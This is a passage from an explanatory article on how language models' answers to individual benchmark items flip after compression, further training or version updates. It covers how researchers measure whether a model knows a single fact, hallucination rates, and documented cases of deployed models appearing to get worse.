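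|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clef-flash, Q4_K_M | 527 | 413 | 168 | −114 | −3.7 |
| Clef-flash, NVFP4 | 769 | 472 | 185 | −297 | −8.4 |
| Clef, Q4_K_M | 436 | 430 | 134 | −6 | −0.2 |
| Clef, NVFP4 | 762 | 560 | 180 | −202 | −5.6 |

The Q4_K_M copy of Clef lost 436 right answers but gained 430 others, so its score fell by only six questions, which is no evidence that compression affected accuracy. Counting only the losses would make the copy seem much worse than the original. The copy does answer about 3% of questions differently, which the score alone doesn't show.

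Flip rates alone do not show whether accuracy fell. Kübler and colleagues found that an 8-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B flipped 8.7% of grades with no loss of accuracy. In another test, they left the original weights unchanged but used 8-bit arithmetic for the attention calculations and their cache, which flipped 9.0% of grades and lowered accuracy by a clearly significant 0.8 points.

### Why close choices flip first

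Compression slightly changes the scores of all the options and, like the rounding errors in repeated runs, mostly flips answers where two candidates are nearly tied. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, derives an approximate formula for the flip rate:

Flip rate ≈ ½ × ρ × d

The margin is the gap in log-probability between the two leading candidates, d is the average size of the shift in this gap, and ρ is the density of margins near zero, meaning the share of almost tied decisions per unit of margin. The formula includes a factor of one half because only a shift that narrows the gap can cause a flip. If 4% of decisions have a margin below 0.1, ρ is about 0.4, and an average shift of 0.1 will flip about 2% of decisions.

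Felicio tested this account on 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 open models. For the typical copy, almost exactly half of the shifts at close choices narrowed the gap. These results cover single tokens that follow identical text, so the formula does not directly predict flip rates for long benchmark answers.

The flips in Clef fit this explanation. The original model gave its preferred option a probability below 0.7 on 17.7% of questions, and these questions accounted for 89% of the Q4_K_M copy's changed answers. Only four answers changed on the 19,233 questions where the original was at least 90% confident. The original was therefore less than 90% confident in nearly all of the 436 lost answers.

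Margins also help explain why gains can offset losses. Any change to a right answer makes it wrong, while a random change to a wrong answer on a four-option question makes it right only one time in three. But Dutta and colleagues found that wrong answers change more easily. On MMLU, the average gap in probability between Llama 2 70B's two leading options was 0.76 when its answer was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. One 4-bit scheme changed 13.2% of the model's wrong answers and 5.0% of its right ones.

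Wrong answers that change also become right more often than expected by chance, presumably because the right option often ranked second. In the Q4_K_M copy of Clef, 430 of the 564 wrong answers that changed became right (76%). Some of the benchmarks offer only two options, which raises this share.

Heavier compression changes more than the answers to questions where the model's top choices were nearly tied. Khan and T (2026), in *One Model, Two Precisions*, rounded the weights of Qwen3 0.6B, a very small model, to different precisions. The 8-bit copy changed 5.0% of the original's answers but had nearly the same accuracy (49.5% against 49.6%). A 4-bit copy's answers differed from the 8-bit copy's on 50.6% of questions, and its accuracy was 36.8%. At 3 bits, the model did no better than guessing.

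Kübler and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B ten times on MMLU-Pro with some randomness, then tested a 4-bit copy. Of the copy's 2,472 flips, 356 (14%) were on items that the original had always passed or always failed. These 356 flips are better candidates for a real shift than those on items where the original's answers had varied.

Even a collapse in accuracy after compression may come from software rather than the weights. In the same study, a 4-bit copy of Llama 3.3 70B scored 17.7%, compared with 57.2% for the original, and 53% of its grades flipped. When Kübler and colleagues ran some checks on the copy with different serving software, the drop was much smaller. They attribute the collapse to a software bug.

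### Answers lost and gained in further training

Further training, unlike compression, is meant to change a model's behaviour. The usual concern is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old abilities as it learns new ones. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, argue that average scores measure forgetting poorly, because remembering one US president does not make up for forgetting another.

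They instead count flips on the same questions before and after training. "Forgetting" is the share of all items that go from right to wrong, and "backward transfer" is the share that go from wrong to right. They compared almost 30 pairs of models on 12 benchmarks, with these main results:

- Continued training of a general model on code or mathematics caused low to moderate forgetting and few gains in other areas.
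- Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow users' requests, also caused low to moderate forgetting, with the largest losses in questions about culture and general knowledge. It brought moderate gains, mostly in mathematics.
- Training a base model to reason, without instruction tuning first, caused similar forgetting but larger gains in mathematics and logic.
- Training an instruction-tuned model on a small set of reasoning examples changed little in either direction. With large sets the results were mixed.

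Larger models generally forgot less. Harmon and colleagues conclude that common training methods cause much less forgetting than earlier research had suggested.

They also warn that when a model loses a correct answer, the test may have failed to elicit knowledge the model still has. Some models trained on code put their answers inside a program, where the grader could not easily find them. Others gave the number instead of the letter when the options were numbers. On the treaty question, such a model might reply "1494" instead of "C" and be marked wrong despite giving the correct year. Gains can be misleading in the same way, since much of the improvement after instruction tuning probably came from models getting better at using what they already knew when given simple prompts.

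The training method greatly affects the number of flips. In *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026) trained Qwen3 4B on 256 medical exam questions and tested it on four unrelated benchmarks. On average, 3.56% of items went from right to wrong and 3.61% from wrong to right, a net gain of 0.05 percentage points. Flips this evenly balanced could come largely from items where the model's choice between answers was close.

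In another experiment, they trained a smaller model, Qwen3 1.7B, on 1,024 examples of a different task at several learning rates, which control how much each training step changes the weights. At the lowest rate, the model kept 97% of its previously right answers on the unrelated benchmarks. At a rate 100 times as high, it kept only 33%, and its accuracy fell by 28 points. After training at the higher rate, a flip from right to wrong is much more likely to reflect a real change in the model's knowledge, though it could still be a failure to produce a usable answer.

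### A check on the chance correction

On multiple-choice questions, a model can guess correctly before training and incorrectly afterwards without forgetting anything. Harmon and colleagues correct for this by assuming that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the k options. If its accuracy is a₁ before training and a₂ after, they estimate the share of items lost by chance as

(1 − a₁)/(k − 1) × (1 − a₂)

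and subtract it from the observed share. The first factor is the share of items that the model guessed correctly before training. The second is the share of *all* items that it gets wrong afterwards.

An original calculation from the same assumptions gives a larger correction. Suppose the model's knowledge does not change and it guesses afresh each time. With 80% accuracy and four options, it must be guessing on 26.7% of items, getting 6.7% right by luck and 20% wrong. When it guesses again on the 6.7%, it will get three quarters of them wrong, so 5% of all items will go from right to wrong. Another 5% will go from wrong to right. In general, the share in each direction is

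(1 − a)/k

The published formula gives only 1.3% for this case because it treats a lucky guess and a later error as unrelated. But a model that guessed an item doesn't know the answer, so it is much more likely to get that item wrong the next time than the average item.

A worked example in the paper does not match its formula either. In the example, accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80% to 70%, and raw forgetting is 10%. Harmon and colleagues put the corrected figure at about 6%, but their formula gives 8%, and the correction derived here gives 5%. The example also implies that no item went from wrong to right, because raw forgetting equals the whole drop in accuracy, although fresh guessing alone would move about 5% of items from wrong to right.

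With four options and an accuracy between 40% and 90%, about two to five points of both the forgetting and the gains are still due to guessing after the published correction. The true figures would be lower, which strengthens the conclusion that forgetting is modest but makes comparisons between subjects or training methods less reliable when they differ by only a few points.

Real models do not guess evenly, and they may repeat the same guess, so no formula of this kind is exact. A better method is to run the original model twice and subtract the share of items that go from right to wrong between those runs. This would also account for other random variation, including random errors on questions that the model can usually answer, which a correction for guessing does not cover. Harmon and colleagues sampled answers at temperature 0.6, so their results could include such errors.

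### New versions of a model

A new version can differ from the old one in its training data, training methods or size. Software engineers call it a regression when something that worked stops working after an update. Machine learning researchers call a regression on a single item a *negative flip*. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) traces the term to 2021 research on image recognition.

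Sheng and Lu tested five updates of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using greedy decoding. In one example, Qwen2.5 correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, while Qwen3 chose the howler monkey. The table shows the change in accuracy and the share of the old version's right answers that the new version got wrong.

| Update | MMLU-Pro: change in accuracy (points) | MMLU-Pro: right answers lost | GSM8K: change in accuracy (points) | GSM8K: right answers lost |
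|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 → Qwen3 | +2.1 | 29.3% | +3.1 | 2.6% |
| Llama 3 → 3.1 | −0.6 | 29.1% | +4.8 | 8.1% |
| Mistral 0.2 → 0.3 | +1.8 | 28.3% | +12.7 | 23.6% |
| Qwen2 → Qwen2.5 | +8.2 | 27.4% | +9.2 | 4.2% |
| Gemma 1.1 → 2 | +14.2 | 24.7% | +35.6 | 4.9% |

On MMLU-Pro, even Gemma 2, which scored 14 points higher than its predecessor, Gemma 1.1, missed a quarter of the questions that Gemma 1.1 had answered correctly. Guessing may explain most of this loss, because MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options and Gemma 1.1 answered only 29% correctly. By the calculation above, fresh guesses with no change in knowledge would turn (1 − a)/(ka) of the old right answers wrong, which is 24% here, almost the whole loss. For the update to Qwen2.5, which started from 41.5% accuracy, guessing would turn only 14% of the old right answers wrong, about half of the observed loss.

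Guessing cannot explain the losses on GSM8K, where models have to calculate a number. Mistral's updated model got 23.6% of the questions that the old version had answered correctly wrong, although its overall accuracy rose by nearly 13 points. Random variation explains only a little of this, given how few GSM8K grades flipped in Faghih and colleagues' reruns.

Close choices also explain flips less well when answers are long. Sheng and Lu tested how well the old version's confidence predicted which of its right answers the new version would lose. On MMLU-Pro, given a random pair of one lost and one kept answer, the old version had been less confident in the lost one 74% to 84% of the time, depending on the update, where chance would give 50%. The figure was 54% to 68% on GSM8K and 44% to 64% on HumanEval, a programming test.

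### How many items really shift

To separate real shifts from noise, Cacioli applied the Reliable Change Index to 2,000 MMLU-Pro items, with ten answers per version sampled at temperature 0.7. Clinical psychologists use this index to decide whether a patient has changed by more than measurement error could explain. For each item, it is

RCI = (p₂ − p₁) / S

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of right answers from the old and new versions, and S is the estimated standard error of the difference. An index above 1.96 or below −1.96 counts as a reliable change.

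By this criterion, 21.3% of items changed between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, and 28.0% changed between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. Average accuracy rose by only 1.6 and 2.8 points, respectively, because some items improved while others got worse. In the Llama update, 11.0% of items improved and 10.3% got worse. Accuracy on half of the changed Qwen items moved by at least 90 percentage points, from almost always wrong to almost always right or the reverse.

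In the earlier comparison with single greedy answers for Llama, 83 of the 329 flipped items (25%) showed no reliable change. This 25% is a share of the flipped items, although Cacioli's summary describes it as the share of unchanged items that were falsely flagged. Of the 425 items that had reliably changed, 179 (42%) did not flip. An item can change without flipping when, for example, its success probability falls from 0.95 to 0.65, because the right answer may still be the most probable one.

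A weakness of the criterion is that it uses the same standard error for every item, although items differ greatly in how much their results vary. Llama 3's answers were all right or all wrong on 1,430 of the 2,000 items, which brings the average error down. For the Llama pair, S is 0.085, so any difference above 0.167 counts as reliable. With ten samples per version, a difference of two answers is enough.

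For an item with a success probability of 0.5, the standard error of the difference is really

√(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 10) ≈ 0.22

and the difference should have to exceed 0.44, which means at least five answers. Under the two-answer rule, an unchanged item of this kind has a 50% chance of counting as reliably changed, instead of the intended 5%. For an unchanged item with a success probability of 0.9, the chance is 24%.

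Cacioli also gives two inconsistent totals for Llama. The 21.3% corresponds to 426 changed items, but a breakdown that leaves out items at the extremes adds up to 591. The total of 591 fits the two-answer rule, while 426 probably reflects a stricter rule of about three answers. Even the stricter rule would flag an unchanged item with a success probability of 0.5 as changed about 26% of the time.

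The consistency of each model's repeated answers gives a rough estimate of how many items were flagged by chance. If no Llama item had changed, a three-answer rule would still flag about 4% to 6% of all items. Subtracting these from 21.3% leaves about one item in six. The Qwen models were much more consistent, so chance would account for only about 4 or 5 points of the 28.0%. Many real shifts therefore remain in both updates, but the share that greedy decoding missed is probably overstated, because some of the 179 items had not changed.

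The pattern across subjects also suggests that the changes are not just noise. Llama 3.1 improved in economics, law and psychology, but more physics items got worse than got better. With Qwen3, law was the only subject to decline. On items that Cacioli could analyse for both pairs, changes in the two model families were almost uncorrelated (0.11), so the shifts depend on the particular models and not just on the questions.

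### Why a flip says more than after a new prompt

A flip between two model versions is stronger evidence of an item-level shift than a flip after a small prompt change, mainly because real shifts are more common between versions. When Kassis gave a model a long professional profile, its answers flipped no more often than between two runs of the same prompt. Between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, greedy answers flipped on 16.5% of items, and most of these items had reliably changed.

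In the earlier calculation, a flip after adding a polite phrase had only a 4% chance of reflecting a real shift. With the same Bayes factor of four, a flip has a 43% chance if 16% of items have shifted, as the corrected Llama figure suggests, and a 61% chance if 28% have, as reported for Qwen. The prior probability of a shift is usually much lower after 8-bit compression than after a new version, and the flips after compression cluster on items where the model was unsure.

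An update can cause a real change in a model's answer to an item without changing its stored knowledge, because the new version may respond differently to the same instructions. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, had successive versions of commercial and open models grade the relevance of passages to search queries from 0 to 3. They used the same prompts for every version and compared the grades with those of human assessors.

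Yu and colleagues used two methods. In the direct method, they asked the model for a grade. In the other, they asked it how well the passage answered each question in a list about the topic, then converted the results into a grade. After the update from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini, exact agreement with the human grades on the 2019 data fell from 55.8% to 35.6% with the direct method, but rose from 39.0% to 45.1% with the list of questions. A general loss of the ability to recognize relevant passages should have lowered both figures. They also repeated the tests three times with the Gemini Flash models, and agreement varied by less than 0.1 points, so random variation is very unlikely to explain changes of this size.

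## Measuring whether a model knows a single fact

To show that a model has lost a fact, a tester must show that the model knew it before and does not know it now. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* that there is no answer key for what a model knows. Researchers therefore have to infer it from many answers or from the network's internal calculations.

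None of the main methods relies on a single answer, for several reasons given in *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025). The answer can change with the wording of the question or the decoding method. Greedy decoding picks the most likely token at each step, so it can produce a wrong answer even when the model gives a correct answer a higher probability overall. And a model that answers "NYC" may not treat "New York City" as equally correct.

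### Ten prompts and 170 answers

The 2024 paper introduced SliCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge), which later studies have reused. Gekhman and colleagues applied it to a version of PaLM 2, a 2023 Google model, that had not been trained to follow instructions. They therefore showed it the format by putting four solved questions of the same kind before each real one. For the treaty question, these might be questions about the years of other treaties, with their answers.

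They used ten such prompts for each open-ended question, each prompt with different randomly chosen examples. Under each prompt they collected one greedy answer and 16 answers sampled at temperature 0.5, for a total of 170 answers per question. They used these answers to sort each fact into one of four categories.

| Category | 10 greedy answers | 160 sampled answers | Share of facts |
|---|---|---|---|
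| HighlyKnown | All right | Any result | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Some right, some wrong | Any result | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | All wrong | At least one right | 17% |
| Unknown | All wrong | All wrong | 36% |

The capital of Toledo District in Belize was a MaybeKnown fact. With some sets of examples the model's greedy answer was Punta Gorda, which is right, and with others it was Belmopan, the national capital.

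The two middle categories, MaybeKnown and WeaklyKnown, held 40% of the facts. The model's answers on MaybeKnown facts flip between prompts even with greedy decoding, and its answers on WeaklyKnown facts flip when testers sample. The weights stayed the same throughout, so these answers could flip without any change in what the model had stored.

Later results support the categories. Gekhman and colleagues trained copies of the model on other facts, and no copy then answered more than 3.2% of the Unknown facts correctly. When they used fewer than ten prompts to identify the Unknown facts, the trained copies answered more of them correctly, so some of those facts had been miscategorized.

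Even with 170 answers, chance can affect which category a fact falls into. If a model answers a question correctly with 90% of all possible sets of examples, it has only a 35% chance of getting all ten greedy answers right. Two measurements with fresh examples would then put the fact in different categories 45% of the time. A model that guesses correctly 2% of the time has a 96% chance of at least one success in 160 samples, so the WeaklyKnown category can include facts that the model only gets right by luck.

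### Following facts through further training

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) use the categories to study forgetting. They define a hallucination as a wrong answer to a question the model answered correctly before training. They exclude the two middle categories, where many answers would flip anyway.

The main experiment used a small model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, trained on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts and tested on HighlyKnown facts held out of training. Accuracy on these held-out facts peaked at 93% while the model was learning the question format, then fell to 78% as it learned the Unknown facts. A copy trained only on known facts scored 96%.

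This control accounts for regression to the mean, which is a concern because all the tested facts started with a perfect record. Comparing the two copies suggests that learning new facts caused about four fifths of the first copy's errors on held-out facts. So a flip in this experiment is much better evidence of a real change than a flip on an ordinary benchmark item.

Kaplan and colleagues used self-distillation to reduce the decline to about 2 points, and the model still learned nearly as many new facts. Self-distillation penalizes the model during training when its output probabilities differ from those of an earlier copy. Learning facts about invented places with realistic names, such as Bergadena, caused errors about real cities like Milan, but replacing the names with random identifiers caused almost none, even with a million new facts. This suggests that the new facts interfered with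 similar stored ones. Accuracy alone cannot show whether the training erased the old facts or made them harder to recall.

Training a model on very little data can also change its answers to unrelated questions. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) sorted about 21,000 facts into three similar categories before and after training Llama 3.1 8B. After training on a single new fact, 3.4% of facts moved to a better category and 5.3% to a worse one. Some facts would also change category if an unchanged model were measured twice, but on average as many would improve as worsen, so the imbalance suggests a small real loss.

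### True answers that a model never gives

*Inside-Out* looks for knowledge that does not show up in a model's answers. Its definition of knowledge depends on a scoring method, which gives each candidate answer a number:

K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs of one right and one wrong answer)

A model has perfect knowledge of a fact if K is 1. Gekhman and colleagues compare external scores with an internal one. External scores use only the model's token probabilities, such as the probability of generating the answer, or of replying "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The internal score comes from a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to predict from the network's activations whether an answer is correct.

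One question was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Google's Gemma 2 9B gave BMW a probability of 76% and Volvo 1.2%, and never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 samples. Pairing each of the two right candidates with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. The generation probabilities ranked three pairs correctly, so K was 0.375, while the probe ranked all eight correctly.

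In the full experiment, Gekhman and colleagues tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers and added the true one if it was missing. On average, K was 40% higher in relative terms with the probe than with the best external score, a gap they call hidden knowledge. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama 3.

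On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. On 9%, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never generated it. After 1,000 failures, the model's chance of answering such a question correctly is probably below 0.3%, so these facts would almost never produce a flip, and the model would seem never to have learned them.

### Objections to probes

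A probe needs training, so it might learn the facts itself instead of finding them in the model. Gekhman and colleagues guard against this by keeping the tested facts out of the probe's training data.

A harder problem is that a probe may detect uncertainty rather than knowledge of the answer. A network could represent BMW as a doubtful answer without containing the information that Volvo Buses is the right one. Ranking the candidates for one question is a stricter test than judging separate statements, but the true answer can still come first only because it seems less doubtful than the others. In the Volvo example, the probe ranked Volvo Buses first but gave it only a 46.5% probability of being right.

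The candidates also came from different sources. The model generated the wrong answers, some of which were probably garbled, while the missing true answers were real names from a database. A probe that gave higher scores to well-formed names would rank the true answer too highly. Adding wrong names from the same database and counting how often the probe ranked them first would show how much this matters.

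When Gekhman and colleagues used the probe's scores to choose among the 1,000 sampled answers, accuracy was 23.7%, compared with 21.2% for greedy decoding. This small gain shows that the scores contain some useful information, but it doesn't settle whether the 9% figure reflects stored facts. That figure is also sensitive to grading errors, since one mislabelled candidate can turn perfect knowledge into imperfect knowledge or the reverse. The experiment also used only one wording per question, and a different wording might have produced some of the missing answers.

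Calderon and colleagues consider it an open question whether methods that examine a model's internals reliably detect stored facts. They suggest that apparently hidden knowledge may be knowledge that a model can recall only in the right context. Their test doesn't need access to the network's activations, so it also works on commercial models.

### Facts that are stored but not recalled

Calderon and colleagues took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and tested separately whether a model had *encoded* each fact (stored it in its weights) and whether it could recall it. To test encoding, they gave the model the article's text up to the answer, then had it either continue the text or answer a question about the missing detail. They chose details that a reader could not easily guess from the text, and switched off reasoning so the model could not work them out.

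They tested recall with four questions, asked without the article's text. Two asked for the detail and two asked in the reverse direction, as in the example of Oasis and the Boardwalk club. They sampled eight responses to every question and counted the question as passed if more than half of the gradable responses were right. They classed a fact as encoded if the model passed either encoding task, and as known if the model passed all four recall questions.

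The tests covered 13 models. Leading models at the time, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but could not directly recall 26% to 34%. Even with reasoning, they could not recall 11% to 12%. Smaller models had encoded fewer of the facts. Gemma 3 had failed to encode 85% of them at 1 billion parameters and 23% at 27 billion.

The pass rules account for some of the gap between encoding and recall. Suppose a model has an independent 70% chance of correctly answering each of the six questions about a fact. It would pass at least one of the two encoding tasks for 91% of the facts, but all four recall questions for only 24%. The model would then appear to have a large recall problem even though it did equally well on both kinds of question.

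Other results are harder to attribute to the rules. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when the question asked for the detail and 74% when it asked in reverse. With multiple-choice options, reverse questions were easier for nine of the 13 models and no harder for the other four. The models could therefore often recognize an answer they failed to produce.

Reasoning also recovered 40% to 65% of the encoded facts that reasoning models could not recall directly, but at most 20% of the facts they had not encoded. Some facts near the pass mark would have passed on a rerun anyway. But reasoning also raised the share of right responses to the same question, which rerunning would not do. So if an answer flips after a tester turns reasoning off, a recall failure is a likely explanation.

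Rewording the questions had no significant effect in any of 104 comparisons. These compared overall results, which can hide opposite shifts on individual questions.

### Right answers by guessing

All these methods have to separate knowledge from luck. The correction for guessing from the previous section does this roughly for multiple-choice questions. On open questions, a model can also decline to answer, and models differ greatly in how often they do.

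Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a benchmark that measures both factual recall and whether a model recognizes the gaps in its knowledge. The testing firm Artificial Analysis, where they work, reports a hallucination rate for each model. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as

Hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong + partial + declined)

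The firm describes this as a model's tendency to guess when it does not know the answer. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. The lowest rates on the benchmark's page are 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 14% for Command A+.

A model with a high rate can still know a lot. GPT-6.2 Astra has a high rate, but only Claude Fable 5.2 scored higher in accuracy. The rate also leaves out lucky guesses, which count as right answers, so it slightly understates how often a model guesses.

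Suppose two models are asked questions they cannot answer from knowledge, and a guess is right one time in five. A model that guesses 60% of the time will be right in 12% of runs. If it guesses afresh each time, its grades on the same question will differ between two runs 21% of the time. A model that guesses 5% of the time will be right in 1% of runs, and its grades will differ about 2% of the time. The first model's grades would flip about ten times as often, though neither model knows the answers.

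Guessing also weakens a right answer as evidence of knowledge. If the first model knows 60% of the facts and always answers those correctly, there is a 93% chance that it knows a fact it answers correctly once. The chance rises to 99% if it answers correctly again in a new run. If the second answer is wrong, the first must have been a guess. Real models sometimes fail on facts they know, so a wrong answer is less conclusive in practice.

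A new version of a model may lose a correct answer because it guesses less often. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the hallucination rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, without a loss of accuracy. If a model cuts its guessing from 90% to 50% and one guess in five is right, it loses eight correct guesses per 100 questions that it cannot answer from knowledge. Each loss looks like a forgotten fact, although the model only stopped guessing. A tester can spot many of these cases by recording "I don't know" separately from wrong answers.

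Even so, these rates describe a model's overall behavior and cannot show whether it knows a particular fact. Artificial Analysis runs each of the 3,000 questions in the current version only once, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

### What a flip means under each definition

The methods rest on three different ideas of what knowing a fact means, and a flip has a different meaning under each.

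Under a *behavioural* definition, a model knows a fact if it reliably answers correctly in every form the tester tries. One wrong answer may be a lapse, and repeated failure on a new wording alone does not count as a loss of knowledge. If the model answered reliably before further training and reliably fails afterwards, it has lost the knowledge, even if the information is still in its weights. This definition suits users, who depend on the answers. But the result depends on how many forms the tester includes, because each extra form can turn a known fact into an unknown one but never the reverse.

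A *graded* definition, such as the share of right answers in SliCK or the value of K, treats knowledge as a matter of degree. Under SliCK, a fact is MaybeKnown if the model's greedy answer is right with one set of examples and wrong with another, so those two answers don't show that the fact changed category. To show a change, a tester needs a full set of answers from before and after, as well as a noise floor. This definition fits the evidence best, since many facts have success probabilities far from both 0 and 1, but it doesn't explain why a model sometimes fails.

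On an *internal* definition, a model knows a fact if its weights contain the information. A flip to a right answer that is hard to guess is good evidence that the information is present, but a flip to a wrong answer is only weak evidence that it is absent. *Inside-Out* cites earlier findings that models can retain information about facts they no longer recall, so even repeated failure after further training does not establish that the information is gone.

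A claim that a model's stored knowledge has changed relies on the internal definition of knowledge, which is the hardest to test. For a commercial model, the best method is probably Calderon and colleagues' encoding tasks. A tester could give the old and new versions an encyclopedia passage about the Treaty of Tordesillas that stops just before the year, and sample several continuations from each. If the old version nearly always continues with 1494 and the new one almost never does, it is plausible that the new version has lost the fact. The tester would still need to try other passages, because the new version may simply be worse at continuing unfinished text.

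## Reports that a deployed model has got worse

Unlike the testers in the experiments so far, people who use a model through a company's website or programming interface usually do not know what has been changed. If the model answers the treaty question with C in March and D in June, the company may have replaced the weights, rewritten its own system prompt, lowered the default effort level or moved the model to other hardware. It may have done so without changing the model's name.

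### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

The best-known dispute of this kind began in July 2023 with *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI's main models at the time. One test had 500 questions such as "Is 17077 a prime number?" GPT-4 answered 97.6% of them correctly in March and 2.4% in June. Articles such as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* brought the result to a wide audience.

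Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers were prime, so the right answer was always yes. They also tested 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March version of GPT-4 called almost every number prime, and the June version called almost every number composite. They concluded that both versions were guessing and that only the default guess had changed.

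Chen and colleagues then revised their paper, adding 500 composite numbers of their own. Accuracy on the enlarged test fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. Their breakdown of the answers gives these figures for each kind of number:

| Numbers tested | March version | June version |
|---|---|---|
| 500 primes | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| 500 composites | 70.4% | 99.8% |
| All 1,000 | 84.0% | 51.1% |

A test made up only of composites would have shown a gain of 29 points.

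A simple calculation suggests that the March version's 84% does not reflect real skill at identifying primes. Chen and colleagues drew their composites at random from between 1,000 and 20,000, and 67% of the composites in that range end in an even digit or a 5. Calling those numbers composite and all others prime would score 83.7%. The March version did badly on the composites used by Narayanan and Kapoor, who had removed every number with a factor below 30, so that the last digit was no help. In the examples that Chen and colleagues print, it correctly classifies 16450 and 9175 as composite but outputs the false claim that 4323 is not divisible by 3.

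The June version had stopped writing out its steps, but it almost certainly retained the knowledge that large even numbers aren't prime. Both versions received an instruction to think step by step, yet the average reply shrank from 638 characters to 4. When Chen and colleagues left out that instruction, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%, so about three quarters of the gap disappeared. On a second task, leaving it out reversed the gap. This task was to count the "happy" numbers in a range, meaning those that eventually reach 1 if you keep replacing them with the sum of their squared digits. With the instruction, accuracy fell from 83.6% to 35.2% between versions. Without it, accuracy rose from 27.0% to 32.0%.

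A third apparent loss came from formatting. The share of GPT-4's programs that passed an online judge's tests as submitted fell from 52% to 10%, because the June version put formatting marks around its code. Once Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, 70% of the June programs passed.

The prime-number test shows that hundreds of items can mislead in the same way as one. A change in the model's default answer flipped its answers on about 95% of the 500 primes. The change was real and far too large to be chance, but the flips had a single cause, so they amounted to little more than one observation about the model's mathematics. Similarly, if the right option were C on every question in a history test, a new version that guessed D when unsure, where the old one had guessed C, would seem to have forgotten a great deal of history. Varying the position of the right answer would expose the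 problem.

Chen and colleagues' broader claim, that the models' behaviour had changed, is well supported. The March and June versions of GPT-3.5 gave different answers to 27% of opinion-survey questions, while two runs of the same version differed on only 2.8% (March) or 7.0% (June). Narayanan and Kapoor accept that behaviour changed, but distinguish it from capability, since a model may be able to do something that a particular prompt doesn't elicit. They also note that this distinction does little to help users whose prompts no longer work.

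### Faults that users noticed first

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain of worse answers, and they were right. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) attributes the decline to three faults in the systems that run the models:

- From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers meant for longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of requests at first. After a routine change in how the company distributed traffic, it reached 16% at the worst point on 31 August.
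- From 25 August, a configuration error on some servers occasionally gave high probabilities to tokens that should almost never appear, such as Thai or Chinese characters in an English reply.
- Also from 25 August, new code exposed a compiler bug that sometimes removed the most probable token from the candidates.

The third fault can make a model fail on a fact it has stored. If the model gives a probability of 90% to C, the correct answer to the treaty question, and the software discards C, the answer will be wrong. The same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next.

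Anthropic's evaluations were not sensitive enough to catch these faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and they did not run continuously on the live systems. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. The faults had different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports seemed to contradict each other.

Averaging also hides such a fault. If a misrouted request was 20 percentage points less likely to succeed, average accuracy over all requests would have fallen by only 0.16 points in early August and by 3.2 points at the peak. But the routing was "sticky", meaning that a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to have the next one sent there too, and that user would have seen most of the 20-point drop. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message misrouted.

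Sticky routing also weakens the evidence from repeated runs. If a user asks the treaty question ten times in one session and gets ten wrong answers, all ten may have come from the same faulty server.

In the incident report *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanked users for detailed reports that helped it isolate the bugs. It also denied ever deliberately lowering quality because of demand, a denial that outsiders cannot directly check.

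### Changes around the model

In early 2026, Claude Code users again complained that its quality had declined. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the cause was three changes to the software around the model. Developers who sent requests directly through the programming interface (API) were unaffected.

| Change | Dates in 2026 | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Slightly weaker results in internal tests |
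| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning after a session had been idle for an hour | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetfulness and repetition |
| System prompt limiting the length of replies | 16 to 20 April | 3% drop on one evaluation |

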